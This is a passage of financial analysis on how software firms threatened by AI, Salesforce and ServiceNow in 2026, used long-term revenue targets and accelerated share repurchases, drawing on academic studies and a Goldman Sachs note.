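US companies can publish optimistic forecasts with fairly little legal risk. Salesforce (2026), like most listed US companies, labels its forecasts "forward-looking statements" under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Investors generally can't win a private lawsuit over such a forecast if the company attached meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if they can't prove that executives knew it was false. The Act doesn't protect false statements about the present, such as how many customers have already renewed, or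 forecasts made in connection with a company's first sale of shares to the public. It also doesn't stop the US markets regulator from suing.

This protection lets honest managers share their expectations, but it also makes exaggerating less risky. The remaining risk is mainly that missing a target can badly damage a company's share price and reputation. Goldman Sachs argued in an earlier report that investors and managers often disagree less about time frames than about predictability, because investors reward consistent companies and punish surprises. Publishing a 2035 target adds another way for a company to disappoint investors.

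A buyback costs more than a plan. If each firm in the example has one million shares and borrows $20 million to buy a quarter of them at $80, the results differ:

| | Safe firm | Threatened firm |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the business | $100m | $60m |
| Value left after the debt | $80m | $40m |
| Remaining shares | 750,000 | 750,000 |
| True value per share | $106.67 | $53.33 |

Long-term shareholders gain $6.67 a share if the firm is safe and lose the same amount if it is threatened. Managers who care about those shareholders will buy back shares only if they believe the price is too low. The signal is weaker if managers plan to sell their own shares soon, or if their bonuses depend on earnings per share, which a buyback can raise even when the business has not improved.

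### How an accelerated share repurchase works

Companies usually buy back shares gradually on the stock market, and announcing a programme does not oblige them to finish it. An older study, cited by Bargeron, Kulchania and Thomas (2011) in *Accelerated Share Repurchases*, found that within three years of an announcement, just over half of companies had bought everything they announced and about a tenth had bought less than 5% of it. Hsu, Hwang and Lee (2018), in *Managerial Commitment to Open-Market Repurchases and Announcement Returns*, argue that investors therefore judge a new programme by how the company carried out its earlier ones.

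An ASR removes most of this doubt because the company signs a contract and pays in advance. Salesforce completed the largest one in history in 2026, in four steps:

1. On 11 March it priced $25 billion of bonds to pay for the shares and signed ASR contracts with five banks.
2. On 16 March it began paying the banks and receiving about 103 million shares, roughly 80% of the number it expected in total. Banks typically borrow such shares from large investors.
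3. Over the following months, the banks bought shares on the market to replace the borrowed ones.
4. At the end, the average market price over the period, minus a discount, determined how many shares the $25 billion had bought. The banks then delivered the rest.

The first delivery implies a starting price of about $194 a share. At that price, $25 billion would have bought 129 million shares. Salesforce ended up with 133 million, at about $188 each. If the price had risen instead, it would have received fewer.

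The bank can profit from choosing when to stop. *Optimal execution of ASR contracts with fixed notional* (2014) analyses contracts that fix the dollar amount, like Salesforce's, and let the bank decide how long the purchases last. Suppose the average price so far is $190 and the price has now dropped to $170. The bank can buy the shares it still needs at $170 and end the contract, while the company gets only as many shares as its money would buy at about $190.

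An ASR also carries more legal risk than an ordinary buyback. Companies that follow certain rules when buying shares on the market have protection against charges of manipulating their share price, but ASRs do not qualify for this protection (King and Teague, 2017, *Accelerated Share Repurchases*).

### Whether ASRs move prices more than ordinary buybacks

GMT Eight's account of Goldman's note cites academic evidence that share prices typically rise more after companies announce ASRs than after they announce ordinary buybacks. In the largest of these studies, King and Teague examined 716 ASRs from 2004 to 2015 and found significantly higher returns around their announcements than around those of ordinary buybacks.

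Earlier studies disagree about how shares perform after a company announces an ASR. Bargeron and colleagues found that when a company announced a buyback programme and an ASR together, its shares gained an average of 1.70% more over three days than the market's movement would predict. The figure was 1.46% for programmes without an ASR, and the difference was not statistically significant. *Not All Buybacks Are Created Equal* (Michel, Oded and Shaked, 2010) found that shares did poorly after ASR announcements. King and Teague put the later underperformance in that study at 8.5% over nine months.

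Studies disagree partly because they differ on what counts as an ASR. No central database exists, so researchers search news reports and company filings, and companies sometimes say they are "accelerating" a buyback when they are only buying faster on the market. One early study apparently counted a $19 billion Microsoft buyback that was not an ASR. King and Teague's result is more reliable because they checked each contract against regulatory filings. But they also found that companies' operating performance declined after both kinds of buyback.

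Even the favourable estimates of the share-price gain from an accelerated share repurchase (ASR) are small next to the losses Goldman warned about. On Goldman's April figures, a 1.7% gain corresponds to a rise of less than 0.1 percentage points in expected long-term growth. An ASR could prompt investors to look at a company again, but the average announcement has raised the share price by far less than a one-point cut in expected growth would lower it.

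Goldman also cautioned that investors might take a large buyback as a sign that a company has run out of good projects. Some research supports that interpretation. Bargeron and colleagues found that companies with fewer growth opportunities were more likely to use accelerated share repurchases (ASRs), and King and Teague found the same for companies whose sales growth was slowing. Goldman Sachs' *Buyback Realities* (2019) found little evidence that buybacks come at the expense of investment. These findings are compatible, since a company may buy back shares because it has little else to invest in.

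A buyback shows that managers think the shares are cheap, but it may also suggest that they see few ways to grow. Ordinary companies can tolerate that impression, but it is awkward for a software firm if investors already doubt its growth. Goldman advised combining the accelerated share repurchase with a clear statement of optimism about growth. But a firm threatened by AI can make the same statement, so investors would still have to rely mostly on the buyback as evidence.

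### What happened at Salesforce and ServiceNow

Salesforce and ServiceNow, two of the software companies that investors worried about most, tried versions of both ideas in 2026. Salesforce acted before Goldman's note, and ServiceNow set its targets on 4 May, a week after the note.

| | Salesforce | ServiceNow |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $63 billion of revenue in the year to January 2030 | more than $30 billion of subscription revenue in 2030 |
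| Yearly growth needed from the latest full year or 2026 forecast | about 11% | about 17% |
| Share price at the close on the day of the target | about $192 | about $92 |
| Later share price | $183 (3 December) | $93 (27 November) |

Salesforce (2026) gave its revenue figure on 25 February and said its board had authorized it to buy back up to $50 billion of shares. The shares fell 3.6% in after-hours trading, according to finanzen.at's *Salesforce-Aktie trotz starkem Schlussquartal tiefer* (2026), but the company published its quarterly results and other forecasts at the same time.

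When the ASR began in March, Salesforce's finance chief, Robin Washington, said it reflected confidence in the "durability" of the company's growth, which investors doubted. The purchase was large enough to be costly, cutting the number of shares by 14%, compared with about 4% for the average ASR in King and Teague's sample. Gerut (2026) reports in *Salesforce turbocharges $25 billion stock buying spree with debt* that the new debt lowered the company's forecast of free cash flow growth from 9–10% to 4–5%, a reduction of about $700 million. The shares fell less than 1% after hours on that news.

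In the quarter to October, Salesforce's net profit fell slightly, partly because of higher interest costs, but its earnings per share rose 13% because the buyback had reduced the number of shares. Investors paid more attention to the revenue forecast for the next quarter, which was a little below what analysts expected. On 3 December the shares fell 4.8% to $183.14, according to finanzen.ch's *Salesforce-Aktie fällt* (2026). At that price, the shares Salesforce had bought for $25 billion would have been worth about $24.4 billion. The wider software sector had recovered much of its loss since March.

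The new debt also magnifies any loss for shareholders. At the December price, Salesforce's shares were worth about $150 billion. Including the new debt but ignoring its other debt and cash, its enterprise value was about $175 billion. If that value fell by the 29% that Goldman calculated for high-growth companies, the shares would lose 34%. The debt would also magnify shareholders' gains if Salesforce turns out to be safe.

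ServiceNow relied more on disclosure. In January, ServiceNow (2026) announced another $5 billion for buybacks, including a $2 billion ASR, but said the main purpose was to manage dilution, the shrinking of each shareholder's stake when a company issues new shares. That is a weaker signal than a buyback meant to show that the shares are undervalued. The same day, the company forecast higher sales than analysts expected, but Bloomberg's *ServiceNow Strong Results Overshadowed by AI Disruption Fear* (2026) reported that this did not calm investors' fears about AI.

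ServiceNow's May investor day covered everything on Goldman's list. Quartr's *ServiceNow (NOW) Investor Day 2026 summary* (2026) gives a market size of $600 billion by 2028 and a stretch goal of $32 billion in subscription revenue in 2030. The profitability target was for revenue growth and free cash flow margin to total at least 60% by 2030, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *ServiceNow lays out path to $30 billion in annual subscription revenue*. If revenue grew 17% that year, the company would need to turn 43% of revenue into free cash flow, up from a forecast 36% in 2026.

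ServiceNow also had a record of growth. Fortune (2026) noted that annual subscription revenue had risen from $3.5 billion in 2019, when Bill McDermott became chief executive, to nearly $16 billion. Investors were still cautious at first. The shares were down 0.5% the next day, and the Canadian bank RBC, which recommended them, called ServiceNow a "show-me" story, according to MT Newswires' *ServiceNow Well Positioned for AI-Driven Growth, RBC Says* (2026). Two days later the shares rose 5.4%, which StockStory (2026) attributed partly to the 2030 goals and partly to new products and partnerships.

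By 28 October, ServiceNow's shares had reached $150.13 as software shares in general recovered. The next day they fell 27% to $109.67, their worst day since the company went public in 2012. Quarterly earnings had missed analysts' forecasts, largely because of an acquisition. Asianet Newsable reports that the company also expected contracted revenue for the next twelve months to grow by 18.5%, half a percentage point less than analysts expected. If investors had expected that half point of growth to be lost permanently, Goldman's figures for high-growth shares would imply a fall of about 17%. By 27 November, the shares were at $92.80, almost exactly where they had been when ServiceNow set its target, according to *ServiceNow Aktie* (2026).

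Two examples can't show whether the shares would have fallen further without the targets or the buybacks. But investors reacted far more strongly to the next quarter's figures than to goals for 2030. They may have used those figures to judge whether the goals were realistic.

Neither target would have counted towards Goldman's 5%, because both were less than five years away. They also didn't directly cover profits after year ten, although higher revenue in 2030 would raise the starting point for later years.

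### Goldman's interest in the advice

Goldman does business with many of the companies it covers. Investment banks earn money from accelerated share repurchases (ASRs) and from selling the bonds that sometimes fund them, so Goldman could profit if managers took its advice, though it was not one of the five banks in Salesforce's ASR. Its strategists and bankers also sometimes address the same audience. In a 2022 Goldman Sachs podcast, strategist Ben Snider and David Dubner, an investment banker who advised on restructuring companies, discussed how managers were responding to pressure on profits.

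The bank can earn fees from AI companies as well as from the businesses they threaten. Besides leading Anthropic's share offering, it joined Anthropic and two investment firms in forming a company that helps businesses build Claude into their operations, according to Simply Wall St.

This conflict of interest is a reason to check Goldman's advice on ASRs against independent research, which is less favourable to them than GMT Eight's summary of the note suggests. Goldman's warning about large buybacks, however, could lose it business. Its advice to disclose more is less clearly self-serving, although analysts who estimate terminal values would be among the first to benefit.
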